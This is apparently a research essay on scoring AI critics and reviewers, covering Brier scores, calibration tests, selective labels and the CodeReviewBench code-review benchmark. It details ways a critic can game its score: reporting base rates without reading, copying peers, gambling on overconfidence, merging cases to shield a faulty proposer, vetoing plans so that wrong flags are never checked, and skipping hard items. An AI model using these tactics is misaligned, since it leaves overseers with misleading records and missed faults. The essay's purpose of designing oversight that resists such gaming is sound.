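Calibration can even count against a useful forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the front-runners wins, so the 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and the second forecaster looks badly calibrated. The second forecast is more informative, though, and it gets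 the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

### Why the empty forecast can still pay

Under a proper score, a critic gains nothing by hiding what it knows. If the honest critic replaced every forecast with 10%, its Brier score would worsen from 0.056 to 0.090. This changes slightly when outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can then score better by making its extreme forecasts less extreme, and they cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated way of settling questions. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a critic that is 99% sure of a fault gets its best expected score by reporting 94%.

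The larger weakness is that the score doesn't measure how much work went into the forecast. Reading the proposals improves the honest critic's score by 0.034 per item, while reporting the base rate requires no reading. If the critic's developers also penalise it for using computing time, training may teach it to skip the reading and report the base rate.

The second weakness is that raw scores from different sets of items are not comparable. In the next table, the honest critic again flags 70% of faulty proposals and 5% of sound ones, and is assumed to always state the correct probability for each group.

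| Base rate | Brier score, always reporting the base rate | Brier score, honest critic | Honest critic's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.109 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.45 |

A critic that says "1%" about every proposal from a very careful proposer scores 0.0099. An honest critic reviewing the usual proposals scores a worse 0.056, so an overseer comparing the two scores would promote the critic that did nothing. Dividing by the base-rate score does not fully solve this, because the honest critic's skill score is 0.08 on one set of proposals and 0.48 on another, even though its ability to detect faults is the same on both.

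Real forecasts show the same effect. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models about 3,000 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Claude Opus's Brier score improved from 0.207 on events settled by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on events settled from mid-2025, which its training data was less likely to cover. But its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034, and its lead over the base-rate forecast shrank from 0.026 to 0.022. Its Brier score improved because the later events had less evenly balanced outcomes, which made them easier to score well on, and because the model was better calibrated on them.

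On the later events, a constant forecast scored 0.216. The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, the larger Qwen model was no better than the constant, and the smaller one was worse. These models are older than today's frontier and had no web access, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems can do. But it does show that a raw score of 0.19 can look respectable even when it mostly reflects which questions were asked.

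Averaging scores over mixed items also gives a critic less reason to get better at predicting rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues take 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses on the 50% questions averages 0.125, where lower is better. One that knows nothing about the rare events but improves its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, so it ranks higher. If the rare events are explosions and the 50% questions are formatting disputes, the overseer would want the opposite ranking, and would have to weight the items by their stakes to get it.

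### Copying the consensus

When several critics review the same proposal, a critic can also hedge by repeating what the others said. Metaculus, for example, publishes a Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones and performs better than most individual forecasters. When a reader asked whether someone could collect endless points by copying it, Metaculus agreed that copying would earn a high Baseline Accuracy score, which adds up a forecaster's performance against chance.

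Comparing each critic with its peers does not prevent this. Suppose one critic gives a proposal a 30% chance of a fault and another gives it 70%. Whether or not there is a fault, one gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the other 0.09, for an average of 0.29. A third critic that reports their mean forecast, 50%, scores 0.25 and beats that average by 0.04. The margin equals the variance of the peers' forecasts, so a critic that copies their mean never scores worse than their average on any item. It gains most where its peers disagree most, which is where the overseer most needs a new opinion.

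Copying other critics' forecasts adds no information, and it can mislead an overseer who treats each forecast as independent evidence. If nine critics have missed a fault and a tenth repeats their average, the overseer sees ten reassuring forecasts. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasters may find human forecasts in their training data or search results, so a claim that they match the human crowd can be circular. They suggest openly giving the system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

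Metaculus's main remedy is a hidden period, during which forecasters cannot see the Community Prediction. Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime for which a forecaster had a prediction in place, and in some tournaments forecasts from the hidden period count for half or even all of it. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which by default use only the forecast standing when the Community Prediction appears, so copying it afterwards doesn't affect that score.

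An overseer of AI critics can go further by running each critic separately and withholding the others' reports until all have committed to a forecast. This prevents copying but does not make the critics independent. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested never saw one another's answers, yet the average correlation between their squared errors was 0.53 on the earlier events and 0.75 on the later ones. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with "a shared base-rate hedging strategy", although models with similar training could also make the same mistakes for other reasons.

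### When only the winner gets a prize

A contest creates the opposite distortion. If an overseer keeps only the critic with the best Brier score, or gives it all the next jobs, the other critics gain nothing from coming a close second. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. If the first claims 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, so they now expect an 80% chance of winning.

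People do this. The winner of a 2017 basketball-prediction contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A critic can take a bigger gamble when many items share a cause of failure. Suppose 100 proposals use the same component, and there is a 50% chance that it is defective and all 100 will fail. An honest critic gives each a 50% chance of failure and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A critic that says 100% for all of them has a much worse expected score of 0.5, but half the time it gets a perfect score of zero and ranks first. Paleka and colleagues describe the same gamble with forecasts that all depend on one election. This can happen without any critic planning it, because an overseer who tests many critics with different biases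 and keeps the top scorer will tend to pick one that was overconfident and lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date, so that no single event decides all the results.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic contest for a single prize can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, but a deterministic rule has only finitely many ways to assign the prize, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery called ELF. For a single event with n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

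1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the others)

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1 with higher values better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and the chances always add up to 1. Forecaster i cannot change the others' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which requires an honest report. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by saying so and 49.4% by claiming 95%.

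ELF's drawback is that luck decides much of the result. With several events, it averages each forecaster's winning chances across them, and with n forecasters, no one's chance can exceed 2/n. If the honest critic and the base-rate critic competed over all 1,000 proposals, the honest one would win only 52% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues' other design, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. That raises the honest critic's chance to about 86%, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of events grows. But I-ELF guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are independent, and proposals from the same source often share mistakes.

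The overseer often doesn't need a contest. Witkowski and colleagues explain that organisations like single prizes because they attract publicity and avoid the cost of making many payments. Neither reason applies to AI critics, since the overseer can reward each one according to its own score. Metaculus takes a middle course in its tournaments, making each forecaster's share of the prize money proportional to the square of their total score relative to peers. It calls this "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. A contest is harder to avoid when the overseer can deploy only one critic.

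### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

To be calibrated, the critic that always says 10% has to know the base rate, and that rate has to stay the same. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without either condition. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains that someone who knows nothing about the process can choose forecasts partly at random and be almost certain to end up calibrated, whatever outcomes occur. The randomness is necessary because an adversary who could predict each forecast could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so the forecasts would never match the frequencies.

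Later work extended this result to every test that uses only forecasts and outcomes and rarely rejects someone who knows the true probabilities. A critic's track record contains only forecasts and outcomes, so if a critic knows the test and wants to pass it, passing is no evidence that it knows anything about the proposals.

Olszewski and Sandroni stress that ignorant forecasts can pass these tests and still be far from the true probabilities. They also constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass, but it requires the forecaster to submit a complete theory in advance, with a probability for every possible history. A human expert could hardly do that, but a frozen AI model comes somewhat closer because the overseer can ask it about cases that never arose. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that a test using only forecasts and outcomes can also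 work if the tester can assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

A second critic makes the problem much easier. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a cross-calibration test by Feinberg and Stewart, which checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of the experts' forecasts. In the running example, the honest critic gave 115 proposals a 61% chance of being faulty, while the base-rate critic gave them 10%. Of these proposals, 61% are faulty, so the base-rate critic fails the test. The honest critic passes because its forecasts are right within each group. The overseer does not need to know beforehand which critic is informed, but at least one of them must be.

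Informed critics can exploit calibration tests too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert whose payoff depends on what a decision-maker does. In the paper's example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 80% of the time. An expert who knows this could forecast an 80% or 20% chance of rain, but could also group some 80% days with some 20% days and forecast 60% or 40%. Both sets of forecasts pass the test. The expert can merge cases in any way, as long as each forecast matches the average probability of the cases it covers.

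A critic could use this to protect a proposer. Suppose the honest critic takes the 115 proposals it suspects, adds 115 that it considers safe, and reports a 32% chance of a fault for all 230. It is still calibrated, but an overseer that investigates only proposals rated above 50% will now investigate none of the 230 and miss the 70 faults that the critic found. The critic's Brier score worsens from 0.056 to 0.075. That deters a critic that cares only about its score, but a critic with a stake in the decision may accept a worse score.

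### Comparing the remedies

The simplest defence against the empty forecast is to measure every critic against the base rate. The overseer should set that rate separately for each stratum, or group of similar items. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 proposals are routine, with a 5% base rate, and 200 are risky, with a 30% base rate. A critic that reads only the label and answers 5% or 30% scores 0.080. Its skill score is 0.11 against the overall base rate of 10%, but zero against the separate base rates. Zero is correct because the overseer already knew the labels. Li and colleagues calculated separate base rates for earlier and later events, but not for each topic.

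The groups must not be too small. If the overseer calculates the base rate after the outcomes are known and a group contains one proposal, the base rate is 0% or 100% and no critic can beat it. Using rates from earlier proposals avoids this. For rewards, it is better to subtract the critic's score from the base-rate score than to divide one by the other. The critic cannot affect the base-rate score, so subtracting keeps the reward proper. Dividing makes the same error count differently depending on how the other items turn out, which can distort the incentive to be honest.

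A poorly chosen baseline is easy to beat. Metaculus's Baseline score compares forecasters with a constant 50%, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. On yes-or-no questions with a 10% base rate, always answering 10% would earn an average of about 53 points. The average across all real scores up to November 2023 was 13. Real questions are often harder, but the example shows that a forecaster can score well against a fixed 50% baseline by knowing only the base rate.

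Scores relative to peers, like the Peer score that Metaculus uses in its tournaments, don't require an estimate of the base rate. They also adjust for difficulty if every critic must answer the same items. But they depend on the quality of the peers. A base-rate critic among wildly overconfident ones will earn a positive score, and a critic that copies others' forecasts will benefit unless the overseer keeps them hidden. The overseer could include the base-rate forecast as a competitor to see whether any critic beats it.

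Reporting discrimination separately can reveal that a critic with a poor overall score is still useful. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, during the summer of 2016. The leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than a forecast based on past climate (0.234) and even a constant base-rate forecast (0.244). But its discrimination was better than the climate forecast's, at 0.044 against 0.032. The model scored poorly overall because it was miscalibrated, which a user can correct by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed after similar forecasts. If both forecasts had been perfectly corrected, the model would have scored 0.200 and the climate forecast 0.212.

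The correction needs fresh data, because with only 86 forecasts, some of the apparent discrimination may be chance. The measure Dimitriadis and colleagues use cannot fall below zero, so even random variation in a critic's answers will usually look like some discrimination. Calibration estimates can also be unstable. Changing the number of groups from 9 to 10 or 11 drastically altered the calibration chart for another of the Niamey forecasts, so Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a method that chooses the groups automatically.

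Discrimination should remain a diagnostic, not become the critic's reward. A critic that assigns 2% to suspicious proposals and 1% to the rest can have the same discrimination as one that assigns 61% and 3.4%. If the reward depended only on discrimination, the critic would have no incentive to give probabilities that the overseer could use.

None of these measures compensates the critic for the work of reviewing. If the overseer pays K units for each point of improvement over the base-rate score, the honest critic in the running example earns 0.034K per proposal, so reviewing is worthwhile only if K is more than about 30 times the cost of reading one proposal. At a 1% base rate, the improvement is less than 0.001, and K has to be about 1,300 times that cost. A payment large enough to make a critic review a sloppy proposer's work may therefore give it almost no reason to read a careful proposer's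 work, even if a rare fault there would be disastrous.

The overseer can also use payment to screen out critics that do no work. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome, and screens experts by whether they are willing to accept it. In the running example, the overseer could charge a fee of 0.01K per proposal and pay K times the improvement over the base-rate score. The honest critic would expect to gain about 0.024K per proposal, before the cost of reading, and the base-rate critic would lose its fee. This works only if the overseer knows the base rate at least as well as the critic does.

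When faults are rare, the overseer can plant flaws in some proposals so that a much smaller payment makes reading worthwhile for the critic. Raising the share of faulty proposals from 1% to 10% this way cuts the necessary payment from about 1,300 times the cost of reading to about 30 times. The critic's probabilities will then include the planted flaws, so the overseer has to lower them before using them to judge real proposals.

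## Can a critic profit from choosing which claims get settled?

The scores described so far assume that the overseer eventually learns the truth about all 1,000 proposals. In practice, many of a critic's claims never get settled, and the critic influences which ones do. It can favour claims that people can confirm quickly and easily, such as typing errors, over design faults that may take years to show. It can also raise objections that nobody can ever refute.

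Suppose a critic can spend an hour finding either ten typing errors, each worth 1 unit to the overseer, or one design fault worth 50. People confirm every typing error the same day but settle only one design fault in ten. Even if the overseer weights credit by value, the critic would earn 10 units on average for the typing errors and only 5 for the design fault. Training on that credit would steer the critic towards typing errors, although the design fault is worth five times as much as all ten of them.

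How fast a claim settles can also depend on whether it is true. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the example of ten questions that each have a 50% chance of resolving Yes this week and otherwise resolve No after five years. Next week, someone who forecast 99% on all ten appears to be an excellent forecaster, because only the Yes questions have resolved. Similarly, a critic that warns of failure in ten such plans would have about five correct warnings on its record after a week, while its false alarms would not appear for five years. Metaculus prevents this by assigning almost every question to a scoring period before forecasting begins and keeping it there even if the question closes early.

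### Objections that block their own test

In what researchers call the selective labels problem, a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. A lender, for example, finds out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) adds the example of an employer, who sees how well candidates perform only after hiring them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could use its records to check whether a computer model was right to reject applicants whom the loan officers had accepted, but not whether it was right to accept applicants whom the officers had turned away.

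A flag that stops a plan has the same effect. Suppose that in the running example every flagged proposal stops and every approved one goes ahead. The overseer then sees 30 failures and 855 successes among the approved proposals, but never learns how the other 115 would have turned out. The honest critic gets no credit for its 70 correct flags and no penalty for its 45 false alarms.

A critic judged by the failures it lets through can improve its record by stopping more proposals. If it flagged another 300 at random from those it would have approved, the visible failures would fall from 30 to about 20. About 290 of the 300 would have been sound, but none of these mistakes would appear on its record. The problem is worse if the overseer treats every unrefuted flag as correct, because any critic whose flags always stop the proposal then has a precision of 100%.

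The bias can pass from one critic to the next through training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on outcomes filtered by a human decision learns how likely an outcome is among the cases the human let through. The paper also proposes filling part of this gap by copying the experts' decisions where they are very confident. A new critic trained this way would inherit its predecessor's most confident vetoes without any check on whether they were right.

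### When the overseer checks mainly what the critic flagged

The bias reverses when a flag triggers an investigation instead of stopping the plan. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as closely related to selective labels. Doctors usually order the definitive test only for patients whose first test looked abnormal, so they seldom discover what the first test missed.

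*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with 500 imaginary patients screened for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of these find another five cancers. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the five missed cancers came from only a tenth of the normal scans. Correcting for the patients who had no biopsy lowers the scan's recall to 57%.

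Suppose an overseer checks all 115 of the honest critic's flags and a random 88 of its 885 approvals. Those 88 will contain about three of the 30 faults the critic missed, so it appears to have caught 70 of 73 faults, a recall of 96%, when its true recall is 70%. Its false alarm rate looks worse than it is, because the checked items include all 45 false alarms but only a tenth of its correct approvals. It appears to have approved 65% of sound proposals, when it approved 95%.

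The overseer can correct this by counting each miss in the sample about ten times, but the result depends heavily on a few cases. If the sample contained one miss instead of three, the estimated recall would be 87%. It has about a 4% chance of containing none, which would make the estimate 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimate of the screening test's accuracy was about as precise as one from a fully checked study of 100 people.

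The correction also relies on assumptions that a critic can break. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two for an exact answer. First, among cases that look alike in the records, the true outcome must not affect whether it is observed. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. A critic violates the first if it requests checks only when it is privately sure of winning, and an unconditional veto violates the second.

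### CodeReviewBench and the developer's verdict

*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a large project, uses developers' actions to settle AI reviewers' claims, without asking the developers anything. It counts a suggestion as useful if the developer acts on it and as a false alarm if not. Every day the system searches public GitHub activity for pull requests (proposed code changes) that any of 25 AI reviewers has commented on. An AI judge lists the reviewer's suggestions and the issues the developer fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixed issues that the reviewer had raised.

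The judge has analysed more than 500,000 pull requests, enough to score 18 reviewers. In more than half of these pull requests, no human did anything after the AI's review. The default filters remove those, along with pull requests opened by bots, and limit each combination of author, project and reviewer to 50 pull requests. About 41% of the data remains. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also run reviewers on a fixed set of 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 issues.

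The ranking depends on how much precision counts relative to recall. F0.5 is a version of F1 that favours precision, and F2 is one that favours recall. The table gives results for five of 11 reviewers during one month in spring 2026.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Rank by F0.5 | Rank by F1 | Rank by F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76% | 47% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 73% | 37% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
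| Cursor | 69% | 35% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Sourcery | 58% | 47% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeRabbit | 55% | 50% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

On the larger leaderboard of 15 reviewers, ten appear in the top five on at least one metric, which means many vendors could choose a metric on which they rank well. Precision rankings roughly agree with those from the 50 expert-labelled pull requests, with a correlation of 0.69, but F1 rankings show almost no correlation (−0.05). Zhang and colleagues expected this because pull request authors fix what matters to them at the time, while experts list issues more comprehensively, so the two groups differ on what a reviewer missed.

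To test whether developers' actions track the quality of comments, the team had experts assess 150 comments without seeing how the developers responded. The experts identified a real issue in 60.7% of them. Across 11 reviewers, the share of comments that experts judged real correlated at 0.69 with the precision calculated from developers' actions. This is decent evidence that developers' actions carry information about quality, although some reviewers contributed only six or seven comments. However, the test covers only whether issues were real, so a typo counts as much as a security hole.

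Whether developers act on a comment also depends on things other than its importance. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined AI reviewers that run automatically on GitHub. Developers acted more often on comments that consisted mostly of code, and the least experienced developers acted on comments five times as often as the most experienced did. One tool's comments led to changes 12.8% of the time when someone had asked for the review and 6.8% when it ran automatically. A vendor could use all three patterns to raise the share of its comments that lead to changes without finding more faults.

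Serious objections can meet particular resistance because the work's author settles them. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that the most common reason for not adopting an AI reviewer's comment was that the design was intentional. This reason came mainly from a project's core developers, who often know something the reviewer doesn't, but they could also use it to dismiss a correct warning about a bad design. CodeReviewBench's rule counts the comment as a false alarm in either case.

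Some evidence suggests that choosing easy topics does not necessarily raise a critic's acceptance rate. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* found that developers rejected 56.5% of CodeRabbit's comments about code that did the wrong thing, and 54–59% of its comments in other common categories, including documentation. Switching topics would therefore have gained CodeRabbit little. A critic trained on acceptance could instead select individual comments that it expects the developer to accept.

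### Does CodeReviewBench resist gaming?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their benchmark is hard to game because gaming it would require changing how thousands of independent developers behave. They call this a design goal, not a guarantee, and list five ways to attack the benchmark, with a defence against each.

| Gaming route | Defence |
|---|---|
| Deploy the reviewer mainly in projects where developers accept everything | The cap of 50 pull requests; optional filters for team projects and human reviewers |
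| Word suggestions so that the AI judge matches them to unrelated fixes | Expert checks; other judge models; a second method of matching |
| Flood reviews with trivial suggestions | Ignored suggestions lower precision; experts rate whether comments are actionable |
| Create projects that use a rival's reviewer and ignore its advice | The same cap; the optional team filter; a search for clusters of suspicious projects |
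| Improve the tool during a known measurement period, then revert | Continuous measurement; a statistical test for sudden changes |

Some of these defences are solid. Three judge models from different companies agreed closely on which suggestions matched a fix, and experts agreed with the main judge on 85.6% of cases where they reached a firm view. The statistical test detected eight sudden changes in reviewers' scores, five of which coincided with updates the vendors had announced. Sabotage would take a lot of resources, because the scores combine thousands of pull requests from hundreds of independent projects.

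The defences against favourable deployment and trivial suggestions are weaker. The cap limits how much one project can contribute but not how many friendly projects a vendor can find, and the filters for team projects and human reviewers are off by default. A vendor could also seek out projects with small changes, because average F1 is 62.5% on changes of up to 50 lines and 34.8% on changes of 1,000 lines or more. As for trivial suggestions, experts rated 98.7% of the sampled comments as actionable, so that rating can hardly distinguish good reviewers from bad ones.

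Trivial suggestions lower a reviewer's precision only if developers ignore them. Suppose a change has two serious faults, and the developer eventually fixes both. One reviewer finds one of the faults and makes two other comments, which the developer ignores. Its precision is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2. Another reviewer finds neither fault but points out eight small mistakes in the documentation, all of which the developer corrects. Its precision is 8/8 and its recall is 8/10, because the eight mistakes now count alongside the two faults as issues that mattered to the developer. The second reviewer gets an F1 of 0.89 against 0.40 for the first through its choice of comments, without changing how any developer behaves.

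The benchmark also scores only pull requests that developers merge, so a reviewer gets no credit for an objection so serious that the author abandons the change, even though the review may have had its largest effect in such cases. It cannot count faults that both the reviewer and the developer missed, either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers complained most often that AI reviews were incomplete. More than half said that AI review missed important issues at least half the time.

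Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They note that a suggestion the developer valued but postponed counts the same as a wrong one, and they call the gap between whether a developer acts on a comment and how valuable it is an irreducible limit of any metric based on behaviour. They also say that a reviewer that produces more suggestions developers act on is indistinguishable from one that has improved. The score can't distinguish them, but an overseer who cares about serious faults would want to. The 0.69 correlation may also weaken once vendors optimise for the score, since the team measured it on reviewers whose vendors had little reason to do so.

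AI developers can already train on this signal. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to prefer comments that programmers had acted on over ones they had ignored. Its F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.50 when they swapped the labels and 0.53 before training. The test had only 60 pull requests, and the margins of error overlapped. Still, if the method works at scale, it will train reviewers to write comments that programmers act on, whether or not they matter.

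Martian, which maintains the benchmark, funded the work and employs most of the authors. One author works at Greptile and another at Augment. Both companies develop reviewers in the ranking, and the expert-labelled set builds on data they had released. Zhang and colleagues disclose these ties and say they audited and revised the data independently. Greptile does well on precision and poorly on recall, so the choice of headline metric affects its ranking, though the default, F1, does not favour it. The code, prompts and a sample of the data are public, so outsiders can repeat much of the analysis.

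### Skipping difficult items

A critic that chooses which proposals to review can improve its average by avoiding the uncertain ones. Sempere (2020), in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, notes that a forecaster judged on its average Brier score should skip uncertain questions even if it knows their exact probabilities. Its expected score on a question with probability p is p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50%. The honest critic in the running example averages 0.056, so it would improve its average by skipping any proposal whose chance of a fault is between 6% and 94%.

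That range includes all 115 proposals the critic suspects. The table shows what happens if it skips them, or instead skips the 885 it considers safe. Improvement is the base-rate forecast's Brier score minus the critic's, and the total is the sum over the proposals the critic answered.

| Proposals the critic answers | Average Brier score | Average improvement | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
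| All 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 33.6 |
| Only the 885 it considers safe | 0.033 | 0.004 | 3.9 |
| Only the 115 it suspects | 0.238 | 0.259 | 29.8 |

The critic gets its best (lowest) average Brier score by staying silent about 70 of the 100 faults. Measuring improvement over the base rate removes that incentive, but the critic then gets the highest average improvement by answering only the suspicious proposals. Answering every proposal is the best strategy only if the critic is scored on total improvement.

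Totals can have the opposite problem, as a 2021 dispute over Metaculus's old points system showed. Metaculus added up each forecaster's points across questions, and on many questions even the worst possible forecast earned some. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo accepted that the scoring rule was proper but objected that it gave forecasters the wrong incentives about whether to answer and how hard to work. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would earn more points than someone who spent an hour on one.

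Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site deliberately gave a small reward for taking part because it becomes more useful as people make more predictions. Accurate forecasters still earned many more points per question. He added that anyone who wanted easy points would do best to copy the existing forecast, which would leave it unchanged.

The running example shows why both sides were partly right. Suppose the overseer uses the Brier score and awards points for beating a constant 50% forecast, then adds up the points. A critic that forecasts 10% for all 1,000 proposals earns 160 points without reading any. If the honest critic has time to read only 100 of them, it earns about 19. The honest critic does better per proposal, as Aguirre argued, but its total is much lower. If the overseer instead awards points for beating the base rate, the critic that reads nothing earns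 zero and the honest critic earns 3.4.

When Metaculus replaced its points in late 2023, it kept a leaderboard that adds up scores against chance, and created another, based on the Peer score, for people who prefer to answer fewer questions. Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, but the winners were lucky people who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had all answered between 30 and 40. Next, it gave anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each with a score of zero, to reach 40. The current version divides a forecaster's total score by their total coverage across all questions, and treats any total coverage below 30 as 30.

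This prevents a few lucky answers from winning, but people above the minimum still have a reason to skip questions. Someone who averages +20 over 40 questions and expects to beat their peers by 10 points on the next one would expect answering it to lower their average to about +19.8. Metaculus acknowledged that its averages could discourage strategic users from answering such questions.

For tournaments, Metaculus adds up the Peer scores and gives zero for every skipped question. Under this rule, the same forecaster would gain 10 points by answering. The remaining weakness is that everyone's Peer scores on a question add up to zero. If all the available critics are equally good at judging chemical plants, none can expect to gain from reviewing a plan for one, even if the overseer badly needs the review.

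### Taking the choice away from the critic

The most direct remedy is to assign items and require an answer on each. Sempere suggests this for forecasting contests, along with a milder rule that assumes forecasters agree with the community's median on any question they skip. An overseer could instead fill in the base rate for each skipped proposal. If the honest critic then skipped the 115 proposals it suspects, its Brier score would worsen from 0.056 to 0.086. The overseer would also have a record of which proposals the critic declined to judge.

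*A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters chose to answer more questions than bad ones did, and that a model of forecasting skill could use this. An overseer can likewise treat a critic's coverage, the share of questions it chooses to answer, as evidence of skill. But the overseer shouldn't reward coverage directly, because a weak critic would then answer everything with the base rate to raise its reputation.

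Assigning proposals still leaves the critic free to choose what to say about them. A reviewer that must comment on every code change could still comment only on spelling. Forecasting firms could similarly build a reputation by setting themselves questions that look harder than they are, according to a remark in the forum discussion *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*. The overseer should therefore assign the question too, such as how likely each proposal is to have a fault that would cost more than a stated amount within two years. Critics could still volunteer other objections, but would earn credit for these separately.

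If the overseer cannot assign cases to critics, it can compare critics within groups of cases of similar difficulty. Zhang and colleagues checked their rankings by adjusting for nine features, including the size of the change and the number of human reviewers. The adjustment cut Greptile's lead in precision over the other reviewers from 7.0 percentage points to 2.3, and moved Copilot from 1.5 points behind the others to 1.2 ahead. The overall ranking changed little, but several leads came more from where vendors had deployed their reviewers than from how well they reviewed. Such adjustments account only for recorded features, so a critic that can recognise easy cases within a group can still choose those.

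Weighting credit by consequence makes a design fault count for more than a typing error, but the opening example showed that this is not enough when design faults rarely get settled. The overseer can also divide the credit by the chance of settlement. If one design claim in ten gets settled, a correct claim worth 50 units earns 500 when settled, so the critic's expected credit is 50. The penalty for a wrong claim has to grow by the same factor, or the critic could gain by guessing. This scaling makes rewards depend more on luck, and it works only if true and false claims are equally likely to get settled, which the overseer can ensure by choosing at random which design claims to investigate.

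A rule for settling each claim, written before the critic makes it, would exclude many objections that nobody can refute. The rule would state what evidence counts, who judges it, by what date, and what happens if the objection stops the plan. If the plan is stopped, the overseer could still test part of the objection. For example, if a critic says a chemical plant's relief valve is too small, engineers can test the valve without building the plant. This test settles a narrower claim than "the plant is unsafe", so the critic should say in advance how much its objection depends on the valve.

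A fixed rule for settling a claim can test the wrong thing. *Mantic Monday* describes an old prediction market on whether the US government would collapse by 2025, which seems to have listed a gold price of $2,500 an ounce as one sign of collapse. Gold passed that price in 2024, but the government did not collapse. The overseer therefore needs a way to void a claim when its rule plainly fails, and someone other than the critic should decide when to do so.

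The overseer can bound a critic's precision by counting all unsettled claims as wrong, then counting them all as right. Suppose that 40 of the honest critic's 115 flags get settled, 30 of them in its favour. Its precision on settled flags is 75%, but the bounds run from 30/115 to 105/115, or 26% to 91%. These bounds hold regardless of why some flags got settled and others didn't. They are a poor basis for rewards, though, because rewarding the lower bound would discourage claims that take years to settle, and rewarding the upper bound would encourage claims that nobody can settle.

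An overseer can learn more from a randomised trial. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing two ways of making decisions without seeing what would have happened in the rejected cases. Suppose the overseer randomly assigns 1,000 plans to the honest critic and another 1,000 to a stricter one, and every flag stops a plan. The honest critic approves 885 plans, of which 30 fail, and the stricter one approves 700, of which ten fail. Random assignment makes the two groups about equally faulty, so the stricter critic must have stopped about 20 more faulty plans. It stopped 185 more plans in total, so about 165 of those were sound. The stricter critic is the better choice only if a failure does more than about eight times as much harm as stopping a sound plan.

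The trial measures only the difference between the critics, so it cannot show whether the plans that both would have stopped were faulty. The overseer also has to let real plans fail to get the data, which rules out the trial where one failure would be a catastrophe. But if plans are already going ahead under a lenient critic, the overseer can silently run a stricter one on the same plans and see whether those it would have stopped turn out badly. This tests the stricter critic's additional flags without stopping the flagged plans, so the critic cannot prevent those flags from being proved wrong.

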